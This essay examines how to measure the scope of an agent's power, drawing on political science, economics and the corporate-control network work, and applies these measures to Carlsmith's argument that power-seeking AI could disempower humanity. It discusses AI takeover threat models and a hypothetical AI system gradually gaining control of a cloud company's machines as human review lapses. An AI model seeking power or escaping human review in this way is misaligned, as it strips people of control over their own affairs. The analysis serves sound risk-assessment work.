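# Measuring the scope of an agent's power: resource share, reach and counterfactual influence

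## What does it mean for power to be local or global?

The scope of an agent's power is which activities and people it affects, and for how long. An agent here is anything that pursues objectives, such as a person, a company, a government, or perhaps an AI system. A harbour master has a good deal of power over the ships in one port and none over the price of wheat. A large central bank can change what people pay to borrow money on several continents. Political scientists began to define the extent of power with some rigour in the 1950s, economists added the question of what an agent gives up to exert power, and AI researchers have since written formal definitions. Some of those researchers think AI systems could take power away from people on a very large scale. Anyone who wants to tell whether this is happening needs to know what it would look like on both a small and a large scale.

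### Between a trillion dollars and all of humanity

A well-known argument about AI risk leaves this question open. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks the case for concern into six premises about what will happen by 2070, each conditional on the ones before it. The first three are that it will become feasible to build capable AI systems that make plans and understand the value of power, that people will have strong incentives to build them, and that safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe versions that still look attractive to deploy. The fourth premise is that some deployed systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways. Carlsmith suggests a threshold for high impact of more than $1 trillion of damage, in 2021 dollars, from all such systems collectively. The fifth premise is that some of this power-seeking will scale, in aggregate,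 until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity. The sixth is that this would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

World output in 2021 was a little under $100 trillion at market exchange rates, so damage at the threshold of premise 4 is about 1 percent of one year's output. That would be an enormous accident, but far short of the end of human control. Suppose an AI system had taken over the payment system of a mid-sized country and nobody could get it back. This case surely falls between the two premises, but neither helps us determine where.

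Counting $10 trillion of damage as a bigger step towards disempowerment than $1 trillion would not fill the gap, because damage doesn't measure power. A nuclear accident could cost $1 trillion and leave nobody more powerful than before. Carlsmith stresses that the damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown is passive. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas an agent seeking power would work against the people trying to stop it. An AI system that quietly gained control of a government's decisions and then ran the economy competently might do no financial damage. Output might even rise, so the takeover would score zero or less on a dollar scale.

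This is a minor flaw in the argument, since the trillion dollars is only a rough marker of seriousness, and Carlsmith warns that several of his concepts are imprecise. A threshold is enough for assigning probabilities in advance, but judging how far things have gone while events are still unfolding requires a scale for power itself.

### Power-to and power-over

In a footnote, Carlsmith defines power within any particular setting as roughly whatever "helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives". Money and computing capacity fit this definition well. A key that opens a single cupboard fits it badly, because it helps only agents who want something from that cupboard. Breadth is therefore part of the definition, although the definition gives no way to measure it.

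Power-to is the ability to bring about outcomes. A woman who can drive and owns a car has the power to get to the coast on Sunday without anyone else having to change their plans. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. A manager has power over an employee if she can get him to come in on Sunday when he would have stayed at home.

*The Concept of Power*, a 1957 paper by the political scientist Robert Dahl, is the usual starting point for power-over. Dahl's definition is that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all the drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but he has no power over them because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman does have power over drivers if he sends them left or right at a junction where most would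 normally go straight. Dahl measures this power as the difference between the probability that B does something when A acts to bring it about and the probability that B does it when A does not.

An agent can reduce other people's power-to without exercising much power-over in the ordinary sense. Suppose a farm upstream diverts a river to its own fields. The farmers downstream can no longer grow crops, though nobody has ordered or threatened them. One can stretch Dahl's 1957 definition to cover this case, since the farmers do end up behaving differently, but they have mainly lost the ability to do things they could do before. Disempowerment in the sense of premise 5 likewise means that people lose the ability to direct their own lives or the course of civilisation, whether or not anyone is commanding them. Looking for AI systems that give orders could therefore miss much of it. Dahl also limited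 power to relations among human beings and human groups, so putting an AI system in the place of A extends his idea, though nothing in its logic rules this out.

### What political scientists count

Dahl remarks that the statement "the President has power over Congress" has some content but isn't very useful. A fuller statement would give the base of the President's power, which is the stock of resources he can exploit, such as patronage and the veto, and his means of using it, such as promising patronage or threatening a veto. It would also give the scope of the power, which is the set of responses the President can obtain, such as the passing or killing of a bill, and the amount, which is the probability of obtaining them, such as a nine in ten chance that the Senate will go along. For comparisons between actors, Dahl adds the number of people who respond. On his account, these comparisons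 have to rest on the responses, while base and means, which describe the powerful actor, serve only as clues.

Before the mid-twentieth century, writers on international politics mostly measured a country's power by adding up its population, territory, wealth and armed forces. The political scientist David Baldwin reports in *Power and International Relations* that some scholars see the turning point in *Power and Society*, a 1950 book by Harold Lasswell and Abraham Kaplan. Lasswell and Kaplan held that power may rest on many different bases, each with its own scope, and that failure to recognise this had "confused and distorted the conception of power itself" (quoted in Baldwin's *Power Analysis and World Politics*). If power has several dimensions, it can increase along one while decreasing along another.

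Baldwin gives an example for each of the main dimensions of power. Power can differ in the matters it affects. Japan may have more influence on economic questions than on military ones, and North Korea may have more on military questions than on economic ones. Power can also differ in the people it affects, and Russia today influences fewer people than the Soviet Union did. The strength of power, which Baldwin calls weight, is how reliable the influence is. A country with a 30 percent chance of getting what it wants in trade negotiations is less powerful than one with a 90 percent chance, other things being equal.

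In *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining*, the economist John Harsanyi (1962) argued that an adequate measure of power must include two costs as well as a list of effects. These are the cost to A of acquiring or using the power and the cost to B of refusing. Harsanyi calls the second cost the strength of A's power, a name that can be confusing because it refers to B's incentive to comply, not the probability that B will. An employee who would lose a small bonus by refusing a request is under much weaker power, in this sense, than one who would lose his job and his visa, even if both always comply. Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, recalls that Dahl welcomed Harsanyi's work in an appendix to his 1961 study of New Haven, though it had reached him too late to use.

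The less an agent has to spend to influence one outcome, the wider the scope of its power on a given budget. Suppose two lobbying groups can each raise the chance that a parliament passes a given bill from 20 to 60 percent, but one spends $1 million to do it and the other $50 million. They look equally powerful on a single bill. But if each has a budget of $50 million and the price per bill stays the same, the first group can do this for fifty bills and the second for only one. This is one reason to watch AI systems closely, since, as Carlsmith notes, people can copy them far more easily than brains.

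"Domain" has several meanings. Dahl uses it for the base of power, later political scientists such as Baldwin use it for the people subject to power, and computer scientists use it for a field of activity such as chess or medicine. "Area" is a safer word for a field of activity such as finance, energy or public information. In political science, "scope" usually means only the matters affected, but describing how global power is requires a wider term. "Scope of power" can mean its whole extent across areas, people and time. Time is included because premise 5 is about permanent disempowerment. An army that controls everything in a city for one week may matter less to the city's future than a planning office with modest influence for fifty years.

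### Power held and power used

Observers of world politics often find that the apparently strong fail to get their way with the apparently weak. Baldwin calls this "the paradox of unrealized power" and considers two explanations. The strong may have had the right resources but used them badly, through bad luck, incompetence or lack of will, or they may have had resources suited to a different task. He prefers the second explanation. Planes loaded with nuclear weapons may help a country deter a nuclear attack, but they were no use for rescuing the *Pueblo* at short notice after North Korea seized the American ship in 1968. On this view, it makes little sense to call an unused capacity power in general, because even an unused capacity is a capacity to get certain people to do certain things.

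The distinction between power held and power used matters for premises 4 and 5. Damage comes from power that someone has used. Permanent disempowerment also depends on power held, meaning what people could still do if they tried and what an AI system could do to stop them. A company that can switch off a region's electricity has power over that region even if it has never done so, though its record would not reveal this. People may already be adjusting their behavior to that power. For example, a council might drop a plan because it expects the company to object, even if the company never hears of the plan. Political scientists call this the rule of anticipated reactions, after a description by Carl Friedrich in 1937. According to Baldwin, it was one reason Dahl later revised his definition of influence to start from what A prefers. An AI system could likewise hold a great deal of power even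 if a complete log of its actions contained nothing untoward.

An agent's actions can also have wider effects than it intends. When the US Federal Reserve raises interest rates, it usually means to influence the American economy, but as Baldwin points out, the effects spread around the world. Scholars disagree about whether such effects count as power. Max Weber's classic definition of power as the ability to carry out one's own will would exclude them, but Baldwin sees no need to make intention part of the definition. Intentions clearly matter for forecasting what an agent will do next. But for judging how much control other people have lost, it seems better to count unintended effects too, because a farmer whose water is diverted loses it whether or not anyone meant to take it.

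### One system or many

Carlsmith uses the words "collectively" in premise 4 and "in aggregate" in premise 5, so his premises would be true even if thousands of separate systems did the damage together and none of them ever had much power on its own. He is less interested than some earlier writers in scenarios where a single actor comes to dominate the world.

The power of a group can be very different from the power of its members. Carlsmith observes that a single human being, unaided and uneducated, would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Yet humans together built Tokyo and the Large Hadron Collider. Adding up the members' powers also doesn't give the power of the group. In a committee of nine that decides by majority, one member's vote usually changes nothing, as when the other eight have split six to two, but any five who agree can decide everything.

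So anyone making a claim about "the power of AI" has to say whether they mean one running system, all the copies of one model, or every AI system. A wider set has more total power but is usually less like an agent. Ten thousand trading programs with different owners and goals might together determine the prices in a market, though none could move a price to a chosen level. It would be misleading to say that anyone controls this market. But the people who used to set the prices have still lost their influence over them, and premise 5 is about what people have lost.

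### Strong but narrow, weak but wide

Dahl thought it would be desirable to have a single figure for how global an agent's power is, but he saw no satisfying way to produce one. For example, he could get each of ten students, almost without fail, to take an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left town. The New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. He believed one could not say whether he or the police had more power unless one was ready to treat the two relationships as comparable.

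Combining the strength of an agent's power and the number of people it affects into one score requires a judgment about how much each outcome matters. A hypothetical electricity company can decide with certainty whether one million households have electricity tonight, while a social media company can change its recommendations to make each of three billion users 0.1 percentage points more likely to read a certain article. The electricity company has much stronger power over far fewer people. Multiplying strength by the number of households or users gives the electricity company a score of one million and the social media company three million. This treats an evening without electricity as equal to reading one article. If the evening without electricity counts ten times as much, the electricity company leads by ten million to three million. The ranking therefore depends on the weights, which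 the concept of power does not provide. Prices provide them for purchasing power, so the value of a car can be added to that of a haircut, but Baldwin finds no comparable standard for adding up the dimensions of political power.

We can sometimes compare two agents' power without weighting its dimensions. The narrowest definition of greater scope that Dahl considers requires A to be able to obtain every response that B can, and at least one more. Extending this definition to people, strength and time gives a partial ranking, in which an agent that is ahead on one dimension and behind on none has more power, whatever the weights. Total and permanent control over everyone is at the top of this ranking, so one can understand premise 5 without a scale. Weights are needed only when each agent is ahead of the other on some dimension.

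Such cases seem to be common. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by their influence over Senate decisions between 1946 and 1954, once for foreign policy and once for taxes and the economy. Only three, George, Hoey and Maybank, were in the high-influence group on both. Magnuson ranked near the top on foreign policy and near the bottom on taxes, and Byrd the reverse. The method was crude because it inferred influence from recorded votes, so a senator who merely guessed which side would win could appear powerful. Dahl calls this the problem of the chameleon. Still, if 34 senators are this hard to put in a single order, a ranking of companies, states and AI systems will depend heavily on the purpose of whoever makes it.

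Each current measure captures only some of these dimensions. The simplest measure an agent's share of a resource, such as world output or computing capacity. Others count its reach, meaning the areas and people it can affect, directly or through effects that spread from one area to another. Formal theorists have developed optionality measures, which count or average the goals an agent could attain from its present position. One can also measure what people can still do for themselves, or measure the agent's counterfactual influence by comparing the course of events with what would have happened under a stated alternative. Political scientists distinguish three "faces" of power: winning decisions, keeping matters off the agenda, and shaping what people want.

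## What does an agent's share of the world's resources show?

An agent's resource share is the amount it holds divided by a total that somebody has to choose. A company that owns 60 of the 100 fishing boats in a harbour has 60 percent of the harbour's fleet, but only 1 percent of the national fleet if the country has 6,000 boats. People who buy fish on the quay care about the company's share of the harbour's fleet, while a minister worried about the food supply cares about its national share. The claim that an agent "controls half the world's resources" means little until someone specifies the resource, the period and the units.

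People can also disagree about what the agent holds. Suppose the company leases 20 of its boats to skippers who decide for themselves where to fish, and manages 15 other boats in the harbour for a bank. It owns 60 boats but directs only 55. If it can take back the leased boats at a month's notice, it arguably controls 75. Its share of the harbour's fleet is therefore 60, 55 or 75 percent, depending on what counts as holding a boat.

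Resource shares are popular mostly because the records already exist. They also include power that an agent holds but isn't using, so a country's steel counts even in peacetime. But a share describes what Dahl called the base of power, which he treated only as a clue to what an agent can get others to do.

### Six quantities in one number

The most widely used index of this kind is the Composite Index of National Capability. It comes with Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, a data set with annual figures for every state from 1816 to 2022. The index uses six quantities that describe a state's population (total and urban), industry (iron and steel production and energy consumption) and armed forces (personnel and spending). A state's score for a given year is the simple average of its shares of the all-state totals for these six quantities.

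Two invented states show how this works.

| Share of the world total (percent) | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Total population | 18 | 4 |
| Urban population | 16 | 6 |
| Iron and steel production | 30 | 5 |
| Energy consumption | 20 | 16 |
| Military personnel | 10 | 6 |
| Military expenditure | 8 | 35 |
| Average | 17 | 12 |

State A scores well above State B, although State B spends more than four times as much on its armed forces. Someone who thought that steel and population size no longer mattered much could drop those two rows. State A would then score 13.5 and State B 15.75, so the ranking would reverse without any change in either country.

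The index weights its components equally, so an extra 6 percentage points of the world's steel raises a state's score by one point, as much as an extra 6 points of the world's military spending. In *Methods of National Power Analysis*, the political scientist Nicholas Kitchen (2026) regards any choice of weights as unavoidable and essentially arbitrary. Like Baldwin, he finds no common standard for weighing one kind of power resource against another. He accepts that the index gives scholars a useful baseline for studying the balance of power among states, though it has had mixed success against the historical record. He objects to reading it as a measure of a state's ability to impose its will.

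A single wrong entry can also badly distort an average of six shares. One version of the data set gave Russia 15.2 million military personnel in 2000 instead of 1.004 million. When Correlates of War corrected this typing error, Russia's score fell from 0.11 to 0.05. Since each component counts for a sixth of the score, the error must have inflated Russia's share of the world's military personnel by roughly 36 percentage points.

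Using output alone avoids the weighting problem but not the problems with data. Kitchen points out that Nigeria's measured output grew by 89 percent overnight in 2014, when statisticians changed how they calculated it, but nobody thought the country had become almost twice as powerful. Military spending is flawed in a different way, because it measures what a government spends, not the forces it gets. Corruption in procurement can increase a country's share of world military spending without adding to its forces.

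### Subtracting what a country needs for itself

A big country also has a lot of people to feed, police and defend. In *The Power of Nations*, Beckley (2018) therefore argues for measuring net resources, which are a country's assets minus its liabilities. Nobody has a full account of those liabilities for two centuries of history, so he approximates net resources by multiplying a country's output by its output per head. He reasons that where output per head is low, people consume most of what they produce and leave the state little to use abroad.

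Beckley's measure is Y × (Y/P), or Y²/P, where Y is output and P is population. If two countries have equal output but one has ten times as many people, the one with fewer people scores ten times higher.

One of his cases is nineteenth-century China and Britain. China looked stronger by total output for much of the century, yet Britain defeated it in two wars between 1839 and 1860 and forced open its ports. The economist Angus Maddison's historical estimates give China nearly twice Britain's output in 1870 and about eleven times its population. Rounding these ratios to 2 and 11 makes China's score 2²/11, or about 0.36, times Britain's, which puts Britain ahead by almost three to one. But the measure does less well for the start of the period. Maddison's estimates for 1820 give China over six times Britain's output and about eighteen times its population, which still puts China ahead by roughly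 two to one, only two decades before its first defeat.

Beckley also found that net resources predicted the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years better than gross indicators did. When he used his measure in recent studies from leading journals, most of the studies' models fitted their data better. This is decent evidence that output alone exaggerates the power of poor, populous countries, but weaker evidence that multiplying output by output per head is the right correction, since other corrections might do as well or better.

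The formula has some odd consequences. Suppose a rich country with an output of 100 and a population of 10, which scores 1,000, annexes a poor neighbour with an output of 10 and a population of 40. The combined country scores 110²/50, or 242, so by this measure the conquest cuts the rich country's power by about three quarters, even if the neighbour costs it nothing. The results would be even odder for AI. Population stands in for the cost of keeping people alive and content, but an AI system's running costs are mostly chips and electricity, so an automated company with almost no staff would get an almost unlimited score. It would be better to subtract those costs directly.

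A deeper problem with judging any measure of power by who wins wars is that the more powerful side may lose. Kitchen remarks that few people would call the United States less powerful than North Vietnam in the 1960s, although it failed to achieve its goals there. A measure that ranks the United States far higher mispredicts the outcome of the war but may still be right about power.

### Resources that do not convert

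Political scientists call the gap between having resources and getting results the conversion problem. Baldwin's preferred explanation is that the strong often have resources suited to a different task. If he is right, an agent's share of resources shows its power only to the extent that the agent can convert them to the purpose at hand. Resources vary widely in what they can be converted to. The owner of a data centre full of AI chips can rent them out for money within days and perhaps use them to train a better AI model within months, but the chips would not help get a blockaded ship into port.

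Money is easier to exchange for other resources than almost anything else, which is the best argument for measuring power by income or wealth. But it buys only what someone is willing to sell, and larger buyers often get less for each dollar. An agent with 1 percent of the world's wealth could probably buy 1 percent of next year's AI chips at close to the going price. If an agent with half the world's wealth tried to buy half of them, it would drive up the price, other buyers would complain, and governments might stop the sale.

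Kitchen concludes that analysts should compare capabilities within one area at a time, where the components they add together are roughly interchangeable. This works best for economic, financial and technological questions, because most of the components have prices. He doubts that anyone can combine naval, land, space and cyber forces into one figure without a definite idea of the war they are for. For each area, he asks for a causal theory of power, an account of how the thing measured produces effects, how likely those effects are, and at what cost.

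A tiny share of resources is sometimes enough to give an agent a lot of power. Suppose every new car contains a $5 valve that only one company knows how to make, and the average car sells for $50,000. The company has 0.01 percent of the value of the car industry, but it can stop the whole industry until someone copies the valve. Kitchen cites the US dollar's central place in international payments as a real example of this type of advantage. The advantage comes from position in a network, so it would not show up in a count of dollars. Conversely, a company that owned 90 percent of the world's sand would get little power from it if everyone could use crushed rock instead.

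### Control without ownership

Shareholders often control far more than they own. Suppose an investor owns 51 percent of company B, which owns 51 percent of C, which owns 51 percent of D. The investor's stake in D is 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51, or about 13 percent. Yet if a majority of shares brings full control, she can choose what D does. If each company has annual revenue of $10 billion, she controls all $30 billion, though her stakes correspond to only about $9 billion of it.

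Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), in *The network of global corporate control*, did this calculation for the world's multinational companies. They began with 43,060 multinationals in a 2007 database and, for each one, traced every recorded shareholding up to its owners and down to the firms it owned. The resulting network had about 600,000 companies and shareholders and a million ownership links. In their main model, whoever holds more than 50 percent of a company controls it completely. A shareholder's "network control" is the revenue of the companies it controls directly plus the revenue those companies control in turn.

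Adding up control along every chain fails when companies own each other. If B owns part of C and C owns part of B, the method counts the same control again on each pass around the loop. Vitali and colleagues illustrate this with six firms worth 1 each. The naive method gives one firm control over 54 units of value, although the whole network contains only 6. They correct for the loops, which reduces this to about 3.7. They also correct for a less obvious error, in which an outsider with a tiny stake in one member of a closely linked group gets credit for the entire group.

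With these corrections, 737 shareholders held 80 percent of the control over the multinationals' revenue. They made up 0.61 percent of the multinationals and shareholders in the ranking. Revenue was less concentrated, with the top 4.35 percent accounting for 80 percent of it. The network also had a dense core of 1,318 companies that owned most of one another. Inside this core, 147 multinationals held nearly 40 percent of all the control, and about three quarters of them were financial firms. Vitali and colleagues call this group an economic "super-entity".

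A ranking by network control can differ completely from a ranking by size. Walmart was at the top by revenue but had no network control, because it held no shares in other multinationals. It could surely still put pressure on its suppliers, so network control also misses some power.

Some companies also seem to rank highly for power they don't have. The Depository Trust Company was 39th, although it holds securities on behalf of banks and brokers, which does not give it control of the companies that issued them. Lehman Brothers was 34th, with about 0.4 percent of the world total, but its control over other companies evidently did not enable it to avoid bankruptcy the following year.

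The main weakness is that control is inferred from shares. Vitali and colleagues tried two other rules that let minority shareholders keep some control, and the results hardly changed, with 763 or 648 top shareholders instead of 737. But all three rules infer control from shares, so their agreement can't show that owners use it. Banks and funds often hold shares as an investment and don't want to run the company. Earlier research cited in the paper is mixed: funds run by Fidelity voted against management only 33 percent of the time, while eleven other fund groups did so more than 60 percent of the time on average. A shareholder's fraction of the votes is also not the same as its chance of deciding a vote. Vitali and colleagues wrote in 2011 that no study had shown or ruled out that members of the super-entity ever acted as a bloc. The claim that 147 companies control 40 percent therefore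 gives an upper limit on what they could do together if they all wanted the same thing.

### When the larger share wins

Even when two agents fight over one thing with the same kind of resource, the larger share may or may not decide the result. Economists often describe such contests with a formula associated with Gordon Tullock:

p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

Here x and y are the resources that the two sides commit, p is the probability that the side with x wins, and m is how much an advantage in resources matters. When m is 0, resources don't matter and each side has an even chance. When m is 1, the contest is like a raffle in which each unit of resources is one ticket. As m gets very large, the contest approaches an auction, where the side that commits even slightly more always wins.

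| m | Chance of winning with 40 percent | Chance of winning with 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.0002 |

An agent with 40 percent of the resources, facing a rival with the other 60 percent, has a 40 percent chance of winning when m is 1 but only about a 16 percent chance when m is 4 (0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 0.6⁴) ≈ 0.16). Nobody knows the value of m for a conflict over control of an economy or a government. It is probably higher in areas where the leader gets most of the gains, which is one reason Kitchen wants analysts to find out whether an area is winner-take-all before they compare sizes.

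The formula assumes that there are two sides, that both commit everything they have, and that a unit of resources is equally useful to each. Relaxing these assumptions can change the answer more than changing m does. Suppose the other 60 percent belongs to six rivals with 10 percent each, all fighting for themselves. With m = 4, the agent with 40 percent wins with probability 0.0256/(0.0256 + 6 × 0.0001), or about 0.98, compared with 0.16 when the same rival resources are under one command. Whether everyone else can cooperate may therefore matter as much as the agent's own share in estimating how far its power extends.

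The outcome also depends on how much of its resources each side commits. If the side with 60 percent can spare only 20 because it has other priorities, while its opponent commits 30 of its 40, the smaller side has a 60 percent chance of winning at m = 1 and an 84 percent chance at m = 4. This fits Kitchen's observation that a stronger but less committed side may win at first and then become distracted, while its opponent keeps coming back.

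### Why a small share can be misleading

A share is a snapshot, and an agent that looks unimportant today may be growing fast. Suppose one holder has 1 percent of some resource and increases its holdings by 30 percent a year, while everyone else's grow by 3 percent. The ratio of its holdings to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and gets multiplied by 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, every year. The holder has half the total when this ratio reaches 1, which takes

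t = ln 99 / ln(1.30/1.03) ≈ 19.7 years.

The holder's share stays small for much of that time. It is about 3 percent after five years, 9 percent after ten and a quarter after fifteen, and it passes half less than five years later. Someone who waited for a 10 percent share before becoming concerned would have used up about half the time available.

A holder's starting share affects the time it needs to reach half much less than its growth rate does. A holder that started with 0.1 percent would need about 30 years, ten more than one that started with 1 percent and grew at the same rate. If the holder with 1 percent grew by 10 percent a year instead, it would need about 70 years.

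All this assumes that the two growth rates stay constant for two decades, but fast growth usually slows as an agent runs out of customers, energy or good investments, and others may copy it, tax it or break it up. If growth fell from 30 to 10 percent after the first ten years, the holder would need about 45 years in total. The example also requires the world's total to grow to 3.7 times its starting size in 20 years. That is possible for computing capacity, which manufacturers can expand quickly, but would be extraordinary for world output. The calculation shows how early one would have to look, and is not a forecast for any particular company.

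### Who holds the resources for AI

Developers need enormous numbers of specialised chips to train and run the most capable AI models, so computing capacity is the obvious resource to measure. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced semiconductors. It also reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two thirds of global AI computing capacity, an average of more than 22 percent each. For states, Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts the United States at about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China at 15 percent. A GPU cluster is a large group of the processors that do most AI work, running together. Segal's figures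 are well over a year old, and the industry's capacity has been growing fast.

These percentages should not be added together or ranked, because the same chip can count toward several of them and each holder has a different kind of control. For example, TSMC might make a chip that Nvidia sells to Microsoft, which installs it in Virginia and rents it to an AI developer. That chip raises the shares of TSMC, Nvidia, Microsoft and the United States. TSMC can decline to make the next one, Microsoft can cut off the customer, and the American government can restrict exports. The developer doesn't own the chip but decides what it computes from day to day.

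AI developers have a tiny share of world output, which is well over $100 trillion a year. Press figures for their current revenue often rest on unnamed sources, so consider a hypothetical developer with annual revenue of $100 billion, more than OpenAI or Anthropic has confirmed. Its revenue would equal less than 0.1 percent of world output. Even that overstates its share, because world output counts only the value each company adds. If the developer paid $60 billion of its revenue to cloud companies and other suppliers, it would have added at most $40 billion, or under 0.04 percent.

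How readily computing capacity converts into other resources determines which figure is the better measure, two thirds of the computing capacity or a small fraction of 1 percent of output. If AI remains one useful product among many, the output figure is probably more accurate. If governments, banks and hospitals come to depend on AI for most of what they do, computing capacity will convert into nearly everything else. Stead and Hobbs suggest that whoever controls such infrastructure could then dictate terms to these institutions. Segal thinks AI companies could already cut weaker states off from computing capacity or models in a dispute over taxes or regulation.

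A strong state can have power over companies even when private investment in AI far exceeds its own spending. Segal reports that American private investment in AI was over $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. These sums are not strictly comparable, but the first is more than thirty times the second. When Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, apparently to punish it. A share of AI spending does not measure the power to do this, which came from law and from the government's position as a customer.

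All of these are holdings of companies and states, not of AI systems. Even the AI Power Disparity Index, a measure proposed specifically for AI, compares the people and organisations that shape the technology. To measure an AI system's own share, one would have to count what it directs, as with the boats that the fishing company manages for the bank. Suppose a cloud company lets an AI system decide which jobs run on 30 percent of its machines. While engineers review the decisions and often change them, it seems right to credit the 30 percent to the company. If the engineers gradually stopped reviewing the decisions and lost the ability to run the machines without the system, most of that control would have moved to the system, but the company's share of the world's computing capacity would not have changed.

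## How can the areas an agent affects be counted?

Rich people and companies don't always have much say in public decisions. In 1957 the fifty largest property owners in New Haven, Connecticut, held nearly a third of the city's real property by assessed value, although they were less than one sixteenth of 1 percent of its taxpayers. To find out whether such owners also ran the city, Dahl (1961), in *Who Governs?*, counted who got their way in each of three areas of public life. This is probably the best-known attempt to measure power area by area, and his critics found most of the problems with such counts.

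### Successful proposals and vetoes

Dahl's areas were party nominations for public office, public education and urban redevelopment. The last was a federally funded programme under which cities bought slum land, cleared it and resold it. According to the review *Democracy's Power Structure*, he used interviews and public records to try to identify everyone who took part in decisions in these areas. He then looked at who had proposed what and whether it was adopted. He counted a person as having direct influence if they successfully initiated or vetoed a policy. So a school board member who made five proposals, got two of them adopted and blocked one of a colleague's would have three successes in education and none elsewhere.

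In each area only a few people had much direct influence, and they were mostly different people from one area to the next. According to Dominic Ricottone's wiki notes on *Who Governs?*, only the mayor and the city's development administrator were consistently influential across areas.

The rich scored low on this count. Dahl listed 238 "economic notables", such as directors of the city's banks and heads of companies with a lot of property there. The sociologist G. William Domhoff reports in *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?* that none of them had a role in the eight education decisions from 1953 to 1959 that Dahl examined, and that party leaders chose the candidates for mayor without them. He also reports that in redevelopment, they and the city's social elite were 27 times as common as chance would predict, but still only 10 percent of the participants. Dahl thought the committee on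 which many of them sat did what the mayor wanted.

Dahl also asked how the leaders of different areas dealt with one another. Before 1953 each area had its own leaders, who mostly left the others alone. They then bargained briefly in what he calls a coalition of chieftains, until Mayor Richard Lee united them under himself. A chieftain might have influence in only one area, but by trading favours with the others he could belong to a group that steered every area. Counting each person's areas separately would miss the group's power.

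If the same people lead in every area, Dahl argues, citizens depend on a single group for information about policies, and its members can pool their resources to persuade or coerce. If the leaders differ from area to area and disagree, citizens hear about alternatives, and each group can counter the others. An agent that dominates three areas may therefore have more than three times the power of an agent that dominates one.

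### Adding and dropping areas

Domhoff thinks Dahl chose the wrong areas. Nominations settle who will hold an office, not what the city will do. Both parties also required their leaders to live in the city, and most of the notables lived in the suburbs. The education decisions included an eye-testing programme and money for school libraries, which business leaders had little reason to care about because many of them sent their children to private or suburban schools. They did care what the schools cost. A Board of Finance, made up mostly of businessmen, recommended a tax rate that the city's aldermen could raise but not lower, and budgets that they could cut but not increase. Domhoff concludes that business had a "hammerlock" on the school system. That may be too strong, since the mayor appointed the Board and its membership doesn't show who gave way to whom.

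The political scientist James Petras argued in *Aseptic Neutrality* (1970) that the larger omission was private business. Dahl considered only matters that government officials decide, so he left out companies' decisions about jobs and investment, which affected most residents far more than library budgets did. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made a related objection in 1962, that a count of decisions misses issues that never come up for decision.

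If we credit the economic notables with influence over redevelopment and nothing else, they have influence in one of Dahl's three areas. If we drop nominations, as Domhoff's argument suggests, the figure becomes one of two. If we then add school budgets and private investment and credit the notables with influence over both, it becomes three of four. Their reach has risen from 33 to 75 percent, though nobody has changed their mind about what happened in any area.

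### Splitting and merging areas

The same thing can happen even when two people agree on what the list should cover. Consider a company that supplies essential software to all of a country's banks, insurers, power stations, railways and shops, and has no influence on anything else. On a list of four areas (the economy, the armed forces, the government and the media), it affects one. Someone else might split the economy into banking, insurance, energy, transport and retail, and keep the other three areas as they are. On that list, the company affects five areas of eight.

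A general who controls the armed forces, the government and the media but does not affect business reaches three of the four areas on the short list and three of the eight on the long one. He leads the company by 75 percent to 25 on the short list but trails it by 37.5 percent to 62.5 on the long one.

A short list also overstates the reach of an agent that influences only a small part of each area. An agent with influence over one bank, one regiment, one ministry and one newspaper affects all four areas on the short list. If each area contains ten such organisations and we count organisations instead, the agent affects 4 of 40.

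Splitting and merging areas can reverse which of two agents affects more of them only when each agent affects something that the other does not, as with the company and the general.

### Ready-made lists

One remedy is to use a list drawn up for another purpose, so that nobody can tailor it to the agent in question. In *The Sources of Social Power* (1986), the sociologist Michael Mann distinguishes four sources of power: ideological (shaping people's beliefs, norms and rituals), economic (organising production and exchange), military (organised violence) and political (control of the state). Separating military from political power is useful because armies do not always obey governments.

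Mann's four categories are sources of power, closer to what Dahl called the base of power than to the areas an agent affects. An agent could use economic power alone to change what hospitals, schools and newspapers do, and it would still score one out of four. Health, education, energy, science and family life have no categories of their own. Mann also thought of societies as overlapping networks of power, so he would probably have objected to treating the four as separate.

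Statisticians have much longer lists. The fourth revision of the International Standard Industrial Classification, which the United Nations maintains, has 21 sections, 88 divisions and 419 classes, so an agent's score depends on which level one counts. The fifth revision splits the information and communication section in two, so an agent that influenced both broadcasting and computing would go from one section of 21 to two of 22. The classification covers business in much more detail than government. An agent that took over a country's army, police, courts and tax office would affect only one section, public administration and defence. All the cooking, teaching and caring that people do for members of their own households falls in a single class, and there is no class for voting.

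Governments also list the systems whose failure would do the most harm. In 2013 the United States named sixteen sectors of critical infrastructure, including energy, dams and nuclear facilities, so an agent that controlled electricity generation could score three of sixteen. The list is about keeping services running and has no entry for public opinion or religion. It is probably the best of these lists for judging how much damage an agent could do, while Mann's is better for judging how an agent might keep power. None of these lists was designed to measure how global an agent's power is.

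### Direct reach and reach through dependence

An agent has direct reach into an area if it can change outcomes there by its own actions. It has reach through dependence if the area relies on something the agent controls. An electricity company has direct reach into energy, and reach through dependence into nearly everything that uses electricity.

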